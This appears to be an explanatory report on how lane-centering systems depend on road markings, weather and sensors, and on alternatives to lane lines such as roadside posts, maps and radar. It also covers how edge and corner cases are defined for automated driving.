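| Junction on Highway 55 with dotted lines for turning traffic, day | Disengaged | Jerked, and the driver switched the system off | Lost the lane, but did not react to the dotted lines |
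| Interstate 94 near the MnROAD test site, day | Not tested | Tried to leave to the left, toward barriers | Tried to leave to the left, toward barriers |

How well lane centering works on a road depends partly on the car. On Interstate 35W, the RAV4's driver had to steer to stay in the lane, while the Ford and the Tesla followed the same lines without difficulty.

At the junction on Highway 55, dotted lines that guide vehicles turning out of a side street run diagonally across the path of cars going straight. The software can mistake such a line for a lane edge if it points more along the road than across it. At night, the Tesla started to follow one before correcting itself. Near MnROAD, a pavement research facility, the correct route crosses a dashed line to the right, but the Tesla and the RAV4 followed the edge line to the left.

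At gore areas with good paint, the cars generally stayed in their lane, and the systems disengaged if the driver forced the car across the line. A car that entered a gore area could follow the lines on either side and keep going, as the Tesla in the Mountain View crash appears to have done.

These observations come from a few passes by one car of each model, so they show what can go wrong but not how often. The researchers did not intend them as a ranking.

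Pike and colleagues also tested whether a dotted line across the opening at an exit ramp or left-turn bay helps a car hold its position in the lane. They used a camera unit from the supplier Mobileye, whose sensor was then the most common in new cars. The test vehicle held its position significantly better past exit ramps that had a dotted line, but the analysis had only 22 data points. The dotted line made no significant difference at left-turn bays. Many of those openings were short and on straight road, so the vehicle may already have held its position well without the line.

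### Width, brightness and dashes

Pike and colleagues also compared different line designs on a Texas test track and on public roads. The most surprising results were for line width.

| Change to the line | Test track in Texas | Roads around Minneapolis |
|---|---|---|
| 6 inches wide (15 cm) instead of 4 inches (10 cm) | Similar detection at night, worse by day | Similar detection distance; slightly higher confidence, but not significantly |
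| Brighter paint | Generally better detection | Significantly longer detection distance |
| More paint relative to gap in a dashed line | Better detection, day and night | Better detection and a significantly longer distance |
| A black stripe after each white dash | Not part of this test | Significantly higher confidence, but no gain in distance |

Geometry suggests why line width makes little difference when the paint is good. In images from the Continental camera described in the first section, a 4-inch line at 10 m is 12 pixels wide, which is already ample, and a 6-inch line is 18 pixels wide. At 90 m, the widths are 1.3 and 2.0 pixels. Extra width should therefore help mainly at long range, or where wear has removed part of the line. An earlier experiment by Davies, which Pike and colleagues review, found that 6-inch lines outperformed 4-inch ones, particularly at longer distances.

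The Minnesota study could not test that idea on worn lines, because it included no 6-inch lines in poor condition. In the study, cameras detected worn 4-inch lines less well than good ones, and repainting a 4-inch line at the same width improved detection substantially. Pike and colleagues describe their evidence on width as inconclusive, but they still recommend 6-inch lines because they expect a worn 6-inch line to be easier to detect than an equally worn 4-inch one.

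The evidence for longer dashes is more consistent. Minnesota's usual pattern is 10 feet (3 m) of paint, then a 40-foot (12 m) gap, so paint covers a fifth of the line's length. Pike and colleagues recommend 12.5 feet of paint and a 37.5-foot gap. This raises the share to a quarter and keeps the 50-foot cycle, which makes repainting simpler. It needs 25% more paint, whereas widening a line from 4 to 6 inches needs 50% more. Neither change had much visible effect on how the cars drove. They handled all the dash patterns normally, even where the Mobileye unit measured a difference.

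A lane marking's brightness at night depends on its retroreflectivity, measured in millicandelas per square metre per lux. The Minnesota sites did not cover a wide enough range to establish a minimum, and the minimums other researchers have proposed vary. Lundkvist and Fors, whose tests Pike and colleagues summarise, put the minimum for lane departure warning at 70 on a dry night and 20 on a wet one. Carlson and Poorsartep found that cameras generally identified lines at 100 or more, but not always reliably.

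In Carlson and Poorsartep's tests, the best results came from centre lines with retroreflectivity values between 50 and 225, and the worst from lines with values between 50 and 75. These ranges overlap, so retroreflectivity alone is a poor guide to whether a camera will detect a line. Contrast with the road also matters. A US study that Pike and colleagues cite found that detection was reliable in most cases when the line was at least 2.5 times as bright as the pavement, and another study proposed a ratio of three to one.

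Black stripes are there to give white paint a dark edge on pale concrete. On a Texas motorway, white dashes followed by black ones worked better than plain white dashes or white dashes with a black border, both with and without sun glare.

### Rain, snow and low sun

In 2021, the American motoring organisation AAA reported that cars left their lane in 69% of test runs in simulated rain, but those cars are now at least five years old. *Research on Reliability of Vehicle Line Detection and Lane Keeping Systems* (2025), a small road study from Vilnius Gediminas Technical University, provides more recent evidence. It uses "lane keeping assist" to mean systems that help keep the car centred.

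The Vilnius researchers drove three cars over two slightly curved stretches of road with damaged lines, 540 m and 320 m long. The road was wet, light snow was falling, and snow lay along the roadside. They drove at 80 km/h and repeated each test three or four times. In one or two runs out of four, the system lost the lane and the driver had to correct the car suddenly.

Isolated failures still occurred on the same stretches when the surface was dry and clean, so the weather was not the only cause. All three cars reacted in time on a straight road with good lane markings.

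The researchers identified failures from peaks in sideways acceleration, which mark a driver's abrupt corrections, so they could have missed failures that the driver corrected gently. The results still show that the same car can succeed and fail at the same place within a few runs, so two safe passes give a driver little reason to trust the system there on the third. In one test, the system handled its limits better by warning the driver with a light, a sound and a vibration, and braking briefly before the dangerous stretch.

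The Vilnius team also simulated a car driving at 60 km/h around a bend with a stretch of line missing. The car stayed in its lane with a gap of 19.52 m on a bend of 9.3 degrees, but left it with a gap of 20.71 m on a bend of 9.1 degrees. The team concludes that typical systems become unreliable at a gap of about 20 m.

Two runs of one simulated controller cannot support such a general limit. If each bend was spread evenly over its gap, a car that drove straight on would be about 1.6 m off course by the end of the gap in both cases. The outcome probably depended on whether the next piece of line was in the camera's view, which will vary with the car, its speed and its position in the lane.

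There is still little evidence from ordinary driving about the effect of rain. In the recordings that Yang and colleagues studied, the odds of a lost-lane report were 2.6 times as high on wet roads as on dry ones, but the data are so sparse that the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 10.

Low sun may impair lane detection more than rain does. In the tests by Lundkvist and Fors, lane departure warning worked 99% of the time on main roads in dry conditions, by day and at night. The figure fell to 92% at night in rain and to 50% with extreme sun from ahead. In the US study on contrast, sun glare reduced detection confidence more than any other factor. On the Texas motorway, Pike and colleagues recorded worse line tracking whenever there was glare. A black stripe beside the white paint can help, although repainting a line does not remove glare.

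### What road authorities have done

The rules for cars barely cover poor lane markings. Since July 2024, all new cars in the European Union have needed an emergency lane-keeping system. According to the Vilnius study, UN Regulation No. 130, which covers lane departure warning, requires a warning by the time the car is 0.3 m past the line, on a straight, dry road with clear markings. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, also tests lane support on a dry track with standard lines. A car can therefore pass without anyone measuring how it behaves on worn or wet markings, and its performance on the road depends heavily on the authorities that maintain them.

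Carmakers have long asked these authorities for better lines. In 2018, according to Pike and colleagues, a group including Ford, General Motors and Toyota asked for well-maintained, uniform lines with more contrast, and for fewer pavement joints and tar lines that run parallel to the lane. Mobileye asked for new lane lines to begin at the gore point, where the roads divide.

In 2011, the European road safety organisation EuroRAP recommended lines at least 15 cm wide, with a retroreflectivity of at least 150 on dry roads and 35 on wet ones. The European Union Road Federation backed these figures in 2013. The dry-road value is about twice the minimum that Lundkvist and Fors found for lane departure warning, which leaves some allowance for wear.

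In the United States, the Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices sets the national standard for road markings, signs and signals. The Federal Highway Administration (2022) added rules that now require road agencies to have a method for keeping certain lines above a minimum level of retroreflectivity. Pike and colleagues urge Minnesota to maintain the lines on all its roads, including those the rules exempt.

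A broader revision of the manual was already under way. In January 2020, an advisory committee recommended changes to help both human drivers and cameras. That December, the highway agency proposed requiring wide lines on many more roads. The Federal Highway Administration (2023) adopted the manual's 11th edition in December 2023 without that requirement.

| Subject | Committee's advice, January 2020 | Agency's proposal, December 2020 | 11th edition, December 2023 |
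|---|---|---|---|
| 6-inch lines | All freeways, plus edge lines on busy highways with limits of 55 mph or more | Freeways, expressways, ramps and all other roads with limits above 40 mph | Not required |
| Dashed lines on freeways | 15 feet of paint, 25-foot gap | At least 10 feet of paint and at most a 30-foot gap, as guidance | 10 feet of paint and a 30-foot gap, or a similar ratio |
| Dotted lines across exit ramps | Required | Required | Required |
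| Dotted lines across entrance ramps | No recommendation | Required | Optional |

The main argument against wider lines was cost. Agencies said the government had underestimated the expense, because they would pay more every time they repainted a line or resurfaced a road. Some also argued that research did not support such a broad requirement. Several said they might stop painting lines on roads where the manual makes them optional, which could lead to more crashes. Roads without lines would also be worse for lane centering than roads with the narrower lines, because a camera can usually find a 4-inch line in good condition.

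The case for wider lines rests more on human drivers than on cameras. The manual's 11th edition notes that widening edge lines from 4 to 6 inches has improved safety at places where vehicles often ran off the road. It adds that 6-inch lines can benefit both people and automated systems, and its new part on automated vehicles supports using 6-inch lines but doesn't require them.

Pike and colleagues point out that the committee's narrower proposal would have avoided some of the objections because it applied to fewer roads. Given their results, a requirement limited to fast, busy roads seems easier to justify than one for every road above 40 mph. Their tests support the exit ramp rule more directly, although they took few measurements.

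The manual has changed little since. A rule in the Federal Register (2026), effective March 2026, made minor technical corrections and editorial changes. States had until 18 January 2026 to adopt the 11th edition or their own conforming version, according to *RIP Mushroom Head*, a Straus News article about the manual's effect on bicycle lanes.

Agencies are probably more likely to use a marking that the manual requires than one it merely supports. In *Traffic Control Devices Manual*, a November 2026 report from the US Government Accountability Office, selected practitioners said they never or rarely deviated from the manual's standards. If that is typical, dotted lines should become common at exit ramps, while wider lines will depend on each agency's budget.

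Cameras' need for lane markings may also conflict with other safety measures. Crossroads' *Exploring the Speed and Safety Impacts of Pavement Markings* (2026) describes a Minnesota project on how the presence of centre and edge lines affects drivers' speed. The idea is that drivers may slow down on a less clearly defined road because it seems riskier. Leaving out lines to slow drivers would also remove what most lane centering systems steer by.

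## What else can a car steer by when it cannot see the lines?

A car that cannot see lane lines can steer by road edges, roadside posts, other vehicles, or a stored map combined with a precise position. A neural network can also estimate where the lines would be, or where a human would drive. Whatever the method, the steering software still needs a path to follow and the curvature of the road ahead. Every method fails in some conditions, and heavy snow affects most of them.

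### Inferring the missing lines

CULane is the usual benchmark for testing how well lane detectors infer missing lines from their surroundings. In *Spatial As Deep*, Pan, Shi and colleagues (2017) built it from more than 55 hours of driving in Beijing, marking up to four lane lines in each of 133,235 images. Where a line was hidden or had worn away, they drew it from context. The test images fall into nine categories, including "normal" and "no line".

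To score a detected line, the benchmark draws it and the labelled line 30 pixels wide. The detection usually counts as correct if the two strips share at least half of the area that they cover together. For parallel strips, this allows an error of 10 pixels in an image 1,640 pixels wide. The final score, called F1, is

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of detected lines that are correct and R is the share of labelled lines that the network finds.

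Recent networks score about 94% on normal roads but only 55 to 57% on those without visible lines. *DiffusionLane* (Zhou and Shao, 2025) and *GFSR* report two of the highest overall scores.

| Network | Overall | Normal | No line |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN (2017), by Pan and colleagues | 71.6% | 90.6% | 43.4% |
| CLRerNet (2024) | 81.1% | 94.0% | 56.3% |
| DiffusionLane (2025), by Zhou and Shao | 81.3% | 94.2% | 56.5% |
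| *GFSR* (2026) | 81.5% | 94.3% | 55.4% |

This weakness is hard to see in the overall score because only 11.7% of the test images lack visible lines, against 27.7% that show normal roads, according to *Focus on Local* (2021). Weighting the 2026 network's category scores by each category's share of the test set gives an average of about 81%, close to its published result. If the network scored zero on every "no line" image, the average would still be about 74%. The overall score can rise while the "no line" score falls, as it did between CLRerNet and the 2026 network.

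If a network reports as many false lines as it misses real ones, a score of 55% means it misses 45% of the labelled lines. Some of these misses may be due to the labeller's choices. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) notes that CULane never defines which four lines to label, and that some labels stop short of the far end of the road. A car also needs only the two lines of its own lane and can combine successive images, so it may steer better than one would expect from the score. Even so, a detector that misses or misplaces so many lines is a poor choice as the only guide on an unmarked road.

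### Road edges and roadside posts

A car can still steer by kerbs, verges and barriers when the paint has gone. *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats detecting these physical limits as a separate task from lane detection. To get a path, the software shifts the detected edge sideways by the distance between the edge and the lane centre. If a shoulder widens by 1 m and the software keeps using the old distance, the car ends up 1 m off centre. Parked cars can also hide a kerb, and a snowplough can leave a bank of snow inside the lane that looks like the edge.

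Roadside posts are easier to use where a standard fixes their position. Rural roads in Germany have delineators, white posts 1 m high that stand 0.5 m outside the edge line and about 30 m apart. *SnowyLane* (Gamerdinger, Wetzel and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a car can reconstruct its lane from these posts when snow hides the lane markings.

Their method first finds the posts with a camera or with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. It then joins each pair of neighbouring posts with a Bézier curve, a smooth curve defined by four points:

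B(t) = (1−t)³P₀ + 3(1−t)²t P₁ + 3(1−t)t² P₂ + t³P₃

P₀ and P₃ are the two posts, and t runs from 0 at the first post to 1 at the second. P₁ and P₂ control the curve's shape. Each lies about a third of the post spacing from the nearer post, along the direction of the road there.

On a bend with a radius of 500 m, a road that starts out straight ahead has moved 0.90 m sideways by the next post, 30 m away. Halfway between the posts, it has moved 0.225 m. The Bézier curve gives the same value, whereas a straight line between the posts would give 0.45 m. The software moves the curve 0.5 m inward to get the edge line, and the centre of a 3.5 m lane is another 1.75 m in. The distance between posts on opposite sides of the road gives the number of lanes. Posts 8 m apart leave 7 m between the edge lines, enough for two lanes.

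### How well did the posts work in simulated snow?

Gamerdinger and colleagues tested the method on 80,000 frames from CARLA, a driving simulator. Of these, 20,000 show summer roads. The other 60,000 show winter roads, divided equally among three levels of snow. The lines are still visible at the lowest level, tyre tracks run through the snow at the middle level, and snow hides all the paint and asphalt at the highest. Half of the winter frames include posts.

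The researchers compared five post detectors with three networks that detect lane lines. The table shows the results on completely covered roads with posts, after training on winter images. Road accuracy measures how much of the lane the system places correctly to within 10 cm. The safety score runs from 0 to 1 and also accounts for how far ahead the system can see.

| Detector | Looks for | Sensor | Road accuracy | Safety score | Road accuracy in falling snow |
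|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCNN | Lines | Camera | 0.28 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| RESA | Lines | Camera | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.11 |
| UFLD | Lines | Camera | 0.14 | 0.66 | 0.09 |
| Faster R-CNN | Posts | Camera | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| YOLOv5 | Posts | Camera | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.12 |
| SMOKE | Posts | Camera | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.45 |
| Voxel R-CNN | Posts | Lidar | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| PV-RCNN | Posts | Lidar | 0.74 | 0.91 | 0.72 |

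The post detectors located the lane more accurately, but two of the line detectors had the best safety scores. Gamerdinger and colleagues explain that a car often detects only one post ahead, while the line detectors have a longer range. The simulated car drove at 50 km/h, so it needed little range.

The researchers used software to add falling snow to the data. The snow nearly eliminated the advantage of two of the camera-based post detectors but barely affected the lidar detectors. The researchers play down the effect of snowfall because the camera systems' safety scores stayed at about 0.9.

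Some of the accuracy figures are hard to interpret. SCNN's accuracy within the image was 0.92 both in summer and, after winter training, in light snow with visible lines. But its accuracy after conversion to road positions fell from 0.94 to 0.06. Snow probably doesn't explain that drop if the network found the lines equally well in the images. PV-RCNN, although trained on summer data, scored only 0.15 in summer but 0.74 in the deepest snow. The conversion to road positions, or the way the test scores them, may therefore account for part of the gap between posts and lines.

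The test also leaves out many of the difficulties of real winter roads. All the roads come from one artificial map with standard posts. On a real road, a plough may have knocked down or buried a post, which widens the gap from 30 m to 60 m. On a 500 m bend, a straight line across 60 m is up to 0.9 m off the road's true course, four times the error across 30 m. The Bézier curve reduces this error only if the software has the road's direction at both ends of the gap.

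A detector can lose much of its accuracy when it moves from simulation to real roads. Zhou and Shao trained one version of their network on simulated roads and tested it on real motorway images from TuSimple, another benchmark. About 26% of the lines it detected were false, and it missed 16% of the real ones. For a version trained on real TuSimple images, both rates were about 2%. The two test sets are not identical, but the gap is large, and it could be larger in snow, since these roads were clear.

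Real snow images with lane labels are scarce, so *HG-Lane* (2026) uses software to turn 5,000 normal CULane images into scenes with snow, rain, fog, dusk or darkness. The altered images keep the original lane labels. Researchers can use them to test how a detector responds to snow on the road, but not how it responds to the changed paths that drivers take around the snow.

SnowyLane is good evidence that the geometry works and that lidar can pick out white posts against snow, but its scores do not estimate how often a real car would stay in its lane.

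### The vehicle ahead and tracks in the snow

A car can follow the vehicle in front by storing that vehicle's successive positions and steering through them. This requires a vehicle close ahead in the same lane, and it fails when that vehicle changes lane, takes an exit or takes a curve too wide.

A car that steers by several other vehicles depends less on any one driver. *Situation-Aware Feedback-Predictive Control Framework for Lane-Less Dense Traffic* (2026) proposes a way to do this on Indian roads, where lane markings are often missing. On each side of the car, the software averages the positions of the vehicles and the road edge, giving more weight to whatever is closer. It then steers midway between the two averages.

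Suppose a car is 4 m from the left edge of the road and 3 m from the right. With no other traffic, its path runs down the middle, 0.5 m to its left. If there is also a vehicle 10 m away on the left, its position counts as 2 m to the left after an allowance for clearance. Weights are the inverse of distance, so the vehicle gets 1/10 and the left edge gets 1/4. The left average becomes (0.1 × 2 + 0.25 × 4) / 0.35 = 3.4 m, and the path moves to 0.2 m left of the car. The car is following a gap in the traffic rather than a lane, so its path shifts as other vehicles move.

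In snow, a camera can see the tyre tracks of earlier vehicles as dark strips, and a car can steer along the middle of a pair. But fresh snow covers the tracks, and tracks from lane changes cross the road at an angle. Drivers who could not see the lines may also have left tracks that straddle two lanes. In that case the centre of the hidden lane may not be the safest place to drive, because the surrounding traffic is following the tracks.

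In *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025), the driverless taxi company Waymo describes a system that takes cues from other road users and distinguishes snow, slush, ice and normal pavement. Waymo gives no performance figures for it.

### A detailed map and a precise position

A high-definition map stores the lane lines as coordinates. If the software has the car's position and heading, it can calculate the car's offset from the lane centre and read the curvature ahead from the map. Carow and colleagues use a map to project lane lines into the camera's view when the real ones are hidden. A map's accuracy does not fall with distance from the car, so it also solves the problem of distant paint covering too few pixels.

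The difficulty is knowing the car's position accurately enough. *All-Weather sub-50-cm Radar-Inertial Positioning* (2020) gives 50 cm, 95% of the time, as an example of the accuracy that automated vehicles need. The car in the earlier examples had 0.85 m on each side. A position error of 0.5 m and a steering error of 0.2 m in the same direction would leave 0.15 m, and less in the 5% of cases where the position error is larger.

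Satellite positioning can be accurate to around 10 cm under an open sky if the receiver compares the phase of the radio signal with the phase measured at a reference station. Tall buildings and tunnels block or distort the signals. The car can instead match what its sensors detect to a stored map. According to *Radar-Based Localization For Autonomous Ground Vehicles In Suburban Neighborhoods* (Kramer and Heckman, 2024), this can fail because weather changes camera images and lidar can confuse places with similar shapes.

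A map can also be out of date. If roadworks have moved the lane by 2 m, even a car with a perfect position estimate will follow the old lane. Visible lines or cones could reveal the error, but under snow the car may have nothing to check the map against.

### Lidar, radar and the ground below

Lidar supplies its own light, so it works in darkness and is less affected by low sun than a camera. It can find kerbs by their height and lane paint by how strongly it reflects the laser, but a layer of snow hides both. Rain, falling snow, fog and dust also scatter the laser pulses and reduce the range, as SlashGear's *What Are Those Spinning Domes On Top Of Waymo Cars For?* notes.

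Radar uses much longer waves than light, and these pass through fog and falling snow. Ordinary car radar cannot detect painted lines, but it can detect barriers, posts and buildings. The 2020 paper describes a car that compares its radar readings with a stored radar map and uses motion sensors to track its movement between readings. Ordinary cars could build the map as they drive. One weakness is that the map may include parked cars that later drive away.

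Ground-penetrating radar sends pulses down into the road, where they reflect off layers of soil, pipes and other buried features. Snow on the surface barely changes these reflections. If a vehicle has surveyed the road before, a car can find its position by comparing the reflections below it with the stored ones.

Matching ground-penetrating radar signals to places on a map is still unreliable. *Ground Penetrating Radar-Assisted Multimodal Robot Odometry Using Subsurface Feature Matrix* (2025) describes the signals as ambiguous, so one pattern may fit several places. *GPR-OdomNet* (2025) uses a neural network to compare successive radar images and estimate how far the vehicle has travelled. That distance helps a car find its place on a map, but to stay centered in its lane, the car also needs an accurate sideways position.

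### Networks that learn where drivers go

The end-to-end networks introduced in the first section need no lane lines, because they learn from human driving. In the basic version, developers pair each recorded image with the path the driver then took. The network predicts a path from the image, and training adjusts the network to reduce the difference between the two paths. On an unmarked road, the driver's path still serves as the correct answer, so nobody has to guess where a line should be.

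The network needs recordings from similar roads and weather. Even with these, it can predict a bad path by averaging several good ones. Suppose 50 m past the start of an exit, half of the recorded drivers have moved 2 m to the right and half have gone straight on. A network that outputs a single path and is trained to minimise the squared error will predict 1 m to the right, a path that nobody drove and that may lead into the gore area. Developers can avoid this by having the network predict several paths, each with a probability, or by giving it the route.

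There is little public evidence on how well end-to-end networks steer without lane lines. CULane and similar benchmarks score predicted lane lines, which an end-to-end network need not produce, and companies publish few results broken down by road marking. An end-to-end network can also use lidar and radar, so a developer who trains one to handle the whole driving task must still decide which sensors the car should have.

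### Are cameras enough?

Tesla removed radar from its cars in 2021 and ultrasonic sensors in 2022, and now relies on cameras. According to Motor24's *Elon Musk usa recuo da Volvo para revalidar aposta da Tesla*, Tesla's chief executive Elon Musk argues that people drive with neural networks and optical sensors, and that cars can do the same. He also argues that extra sensors produce contradictory data and complicate the system. He took Volvo's decision to drop lidar from two models as confirmation. But Volvo dropped it after its lidar supplier became insolvent, so the decision is little evidence of whether lidar helps.

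Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov argued the opposite in a talk that TechRadar's *Waymo CEO says camera-only self-driving systems can’t support fully autonomous driving systems* reported in August 2026. He accepts that cameras can roughly match a human driver, but expects their safety to level off below what a driverless car needs. IT之家's *直指特斯拉纯视觉路线，Waymo CEO 多尔戈夫阐释多传感器融合自动驾驶技术逻辑* covers the talk in more detail and gives his examples. In a dust storm in Phoenix, lidar clearly detected a pedestrian whom the cameras could hardly see. In another case, a branch caught in a wiper blocked some of the cameras, and the car drove itself back to the depot using its other sensors.

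Dolgov also considers cameras a reasonable choice for driver assistance, so the two sides disagree more about driverless cars than about lane centering, where a human is the backup.

People can steer by sight, but that does not show that today's cameras and software can do it equally well. People also drive worse in bad weather. Gamerdinger and colleagues cite increases of 70 to 80% in accidents and injuries in rain and snow. A driverless car that saw only as well as a person would still face some of that risk.

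More training data can help a camera-based system generalise, but the data has to include the difficult conditions. When SCNN was trained only on SnowyLane's summer images, its accuracy within the image fell from 0.92 in summer to 0.04 on roads completely covered by snow. Training on winter images raised the latter figure to 0.75. UFLD still scored 0.62 without winter training, but Gamerdinger and colleagues attribute this to the fixed layout of the simulated roads, which all had two lanes of the same width.

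Crash records do not yet settle the dispute. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, with 82% fewer injury crashes than the company's human benchmark, according to SlashGear. Tesla's driverless taxis had covered only about 380,000 miles in their first year, and the two companies drive in different places and conditions. Waymo's record is evidence that a car with several kinds of sensor can be safe, but it does not show how much each kind contributes. A later section covers the federal investigation of Tesla's camera-only system.

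For lane position, the argument that different sensors fail in different conditions holds up well in darkness and glare, but less well in snow.

| Source of guidance | Darkness or low sun | Roadworks that move the lane | Heavy snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Poor light or glare can hide the lines | Sees new lines, but old ones can mislead it | Snow hides the lines and may block the lens |
| Lidar | Largely unaffected | Sees new barriers and cones | Snow hides paint and kerbs and scatters the pulses |
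| Car radar with a stored map | Unaffected | Position may be correct, but the mapped lane is wrong | Still works, though snowbanks may change the scene |
| Satellite position with a stored map | Unaffected | Position may be correct, but the mapped lane is wrong | Still works under an open sky |
| Ground-penetrating radar with a stored map | Unaffected | Position may be correct, but the mapped lane is wrong | Largely unaffected, but matching is unreliable |

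Sensors fail together far more often when their failures share a cause. Suppose a camera and a lidar each lose the lane for 1% of driving time. If the failures were independent, both would lose it together for 0.01% of driving time, or one hour in 10,000. Now suppose each sensor still fails for 1% of driving time, but only in the snowiest 2% of driving, when it fails half the time. Even if the failures are independent within those hours, both sensors lose the lane together for 0.5% of all driving time, or one hour in 200, which is 50 times as often.

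When snow hides the lines, a car can still use radar and satellite positioning to locate the mapped lane, because snow does not stop their signals. But knowing where the lane is does not show whether a snowbank now covers half of it. For that, the car needs its cameras, lidar and radar to detect the bank, and software to recognise it as an obstacle rather than a new road edge.

Waymo has driven tens of thousands of miles in snow and fits its sensors with heaters and automatic cleaning. But in April 2026 it was still testing its newest system with a human safety driver in the snow of California's Sierra Nevada, according to KUNR's *Self-driving cars test in Truckee snow as officials cite lack of notification* (2026). *Waymo is coming to Toronto. Will its self-driving cars be winter-ready?* (Hughes, 2026) cites experts who consider snow a solvable problem that will take more training data and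 time. Waymo also sets rules for the weather its cars may operate in in each city, so in some conditions they may not drive at all.

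## How does a combination of ordinary conditions become an edge case?

A combination of ordinary conditions becomes an edge case when a system's training data and requirements cover the conditions separately but rarely together. The car may still handle the combination, but it is most likely to fail when each condition reduces the same margin, when one disables the backup for handling another, or when one changes how the car should interpret another.

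### Edge cases and corner cases

*Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), a literature review, notes that papers often use "edge case" and "corner case" as synonyms. In *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024), Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues found no unified definition of "edge case". In one distinction they describe, an edge case has one parameter at an extreme, such as exceptionally low visibility, while a corner case combines individually normal conditions, such as moderate rain, a curved road, dense traffic and sudden braking.

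Another well-known definition, which Connected Automated Driving's *Topics to be addressed for edge cases* (2021) attributes to Phil Koopman, is that an edge case is a rare situation that still needs specific design attention. Koopman has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) takes the same approach and gives the combination of an icy road, low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian in the roadway as an example of a corner case. Designers should expect each of these conditions, and only the combination may be rare. If the design process has missed the combination, it is also an edge case until engineers deal with it.

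Standards documents disagree on definitions. ARCADE's *Proceedings Workshop Edge cases* (2021) records that a German specification and a United Nations working group define the terms differently. BSI's *Corner case* (2020) shows that the British standards body changed its definition of a corner case within a year. The January version required each value to be within the system's capabilities, but the October version required only a "rare but plausible combination" of two or more values. A note in BSI's *Edge case* (2022) describes a corner case as a combination of values that are themselves rare. Low sun on a wet road could meet the January definition but probably not the one in the note, since neither condition is rare.

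For a system that learns from examples, what matters is whether its training data resemble the situation. A situation unlike the training data is out-of-distribution. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, use this idea to define a corner case as a new observation for which

P(x, y) ≈ 0

where x is what the sensor records, y is the correct label, and P is the probability distribution of the training data. The unfamiliar part may be one object in a normal scene, such as an animal that the network has never seen, or the appearance of the whole image, as in fog.

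Whether a situation is a corner case depends on the system. Schmidt and colleagues point out that an older classification lists a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler operate only in traffic jams. For a network trained only on traffic jams, an empty road would be the corner case.

Taken literally, the formula covers every new photograph, because no two are identical pixel for pixel. Someone has to decide how similar two images must be to count as the same. Schmidt and colleagues compare images by the average activity in a network's internal channels, and one of their detectors measures the distance from a new image to its 50th-nearest training image.

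### Damp roads and hand-held stop signs

Koopman has since moved closer to the machine-learning view in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026). He now counts a situation as an edge case if the training data under-represent it, even if it is common on the road. His team once found that a perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training data apparently included no rain or construction zones, where people often wear yellow.

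One of his examples is damp pavement. Suppose a developer has collected one group of data on dry days and another on wet days. After the rain stops, the road is damp, a condition neither group covers. The system might arbitrarily treat the road as fully dry or fully wet, when the right response may be somewhere in between.

Damp pavement is not extreme, so a check for values outside the range of the training data would miss it. The check would work better for Koopman's contrasting example, a frozen or flooded road, which lies far outside that range. A half-dry road may be harder for a lane camera than a wet one, because tyres can leave pale, dry strips parallel to the lane.

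His other main example involves a person, a pole and a stop sign, all of which appear in any good training set. If the pole is fixed in the ground and a pedestrian is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the pedestrian cross if they want to, and then go. If the pole is loose and a construction worker is holding it, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign from "stop" to "slow".

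The only visible difference may be whether the pole touches the ground at the roadside. A high-visibility vest would help identify the worker, but some workers may not wear one, and the construction zone may be hidden around a corner. A system could recognise all three objects correctly and still drive off too early.

### Does this make every mistake an edge case?

Koopman goes further, writing that unless the equipment is defective, a car that makes a mistake has "by definition" met something it was under-trained on. He acknowledges in a note that some readers will object. The obvious objection is that "edge case" cannot explain a failure if the failure is the only evidence that the situation was an edge case.

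The objection succeeds against this additional claim but not against the definition. A car can make mistakes even in situations that its training data cover well. More training images will not help if glare has hidden the line, if developers trained the network to average two correct paths, or if a cap on steering torque makes the car run wide.

A network may also cope with conditions absent from its training data. So it makes sense to measure how well the data cover a situation without looking at whether the car failed, for example by counting similar training images. Engineers can then test whether mistakes are more common where coverage is poor. Schmidt and colleagues tried something similar on a small scale, using three densities of artificial fog. The more a density reduced the accuracy of their networks, the more easily a detector could tell the foggy images from the training data.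 Three densities of one kind of fog are too few to establish a general rule.

The definition by Schmidt and colleagues has the opposite weakness, because a situation stops being a corner case as soon as developers add it to the training data, even if the car still fails. Koopman warns that such retraining may not work, and cites a school district that tried without success to help Waymo's cars learn to stop for school buses.

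*Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of AI safety methods, defines a corner case as any input that leads to unexpected or incorrect behaviour, whatever the cause. This definition is reasonable for collecting failures for testing, but engineers still have to find out why each one happened.

Koopman's definition is most useful as an answer to companies that excuse a failure by calling the situation rare, because how often drivers meet a situation doesn't show whether the system was prepared for it.

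### How a combination goes missing from the data

Each condition can be well represented in a dataset while the combination is almost absent. Suppose worn paint appears in 2% of training images, a wet road in 10%, low sun in 5% and a bend in 10%. If the conditions are independent, all four appear together in

0.02 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.00001

or one image in 100,000. A dataset the size of CULane, with about 133,000 images, would contain one or two examples.

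A network that has learned to handle worn paint and wet roads separately can often handle both together if they affect the image independently. Its behavior is much harder to predict when the two effects interact.

Schmidt and colleagues tested one such combination by adding artificial fog to pictures of roads with lost cargo and other unexpected obstacles. They then used two networks to detect the obstacles. They set each network's threshold low enough to catch 95% of the obstacle pixels and measured how much of the rest of the image the network wrongly flagged.

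| Fog | False alarms, U3HS network | False alarms, P2F network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.1% | 16.8% |
| Light | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Medium | 43.8% | 15.3% |
| Dense | 40.8% | 17.6% |

Light fog had only a minor effect on how well the networks labelled ordinary street scenes, but it made obstacles much harder for U3HS to separate from the road. P2F's performance hardly changed. Because the same combination can impair one system but not another, a list of dangerous combinations drawn up for one car may not apply to the next.

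### Why harmless conditions fail together

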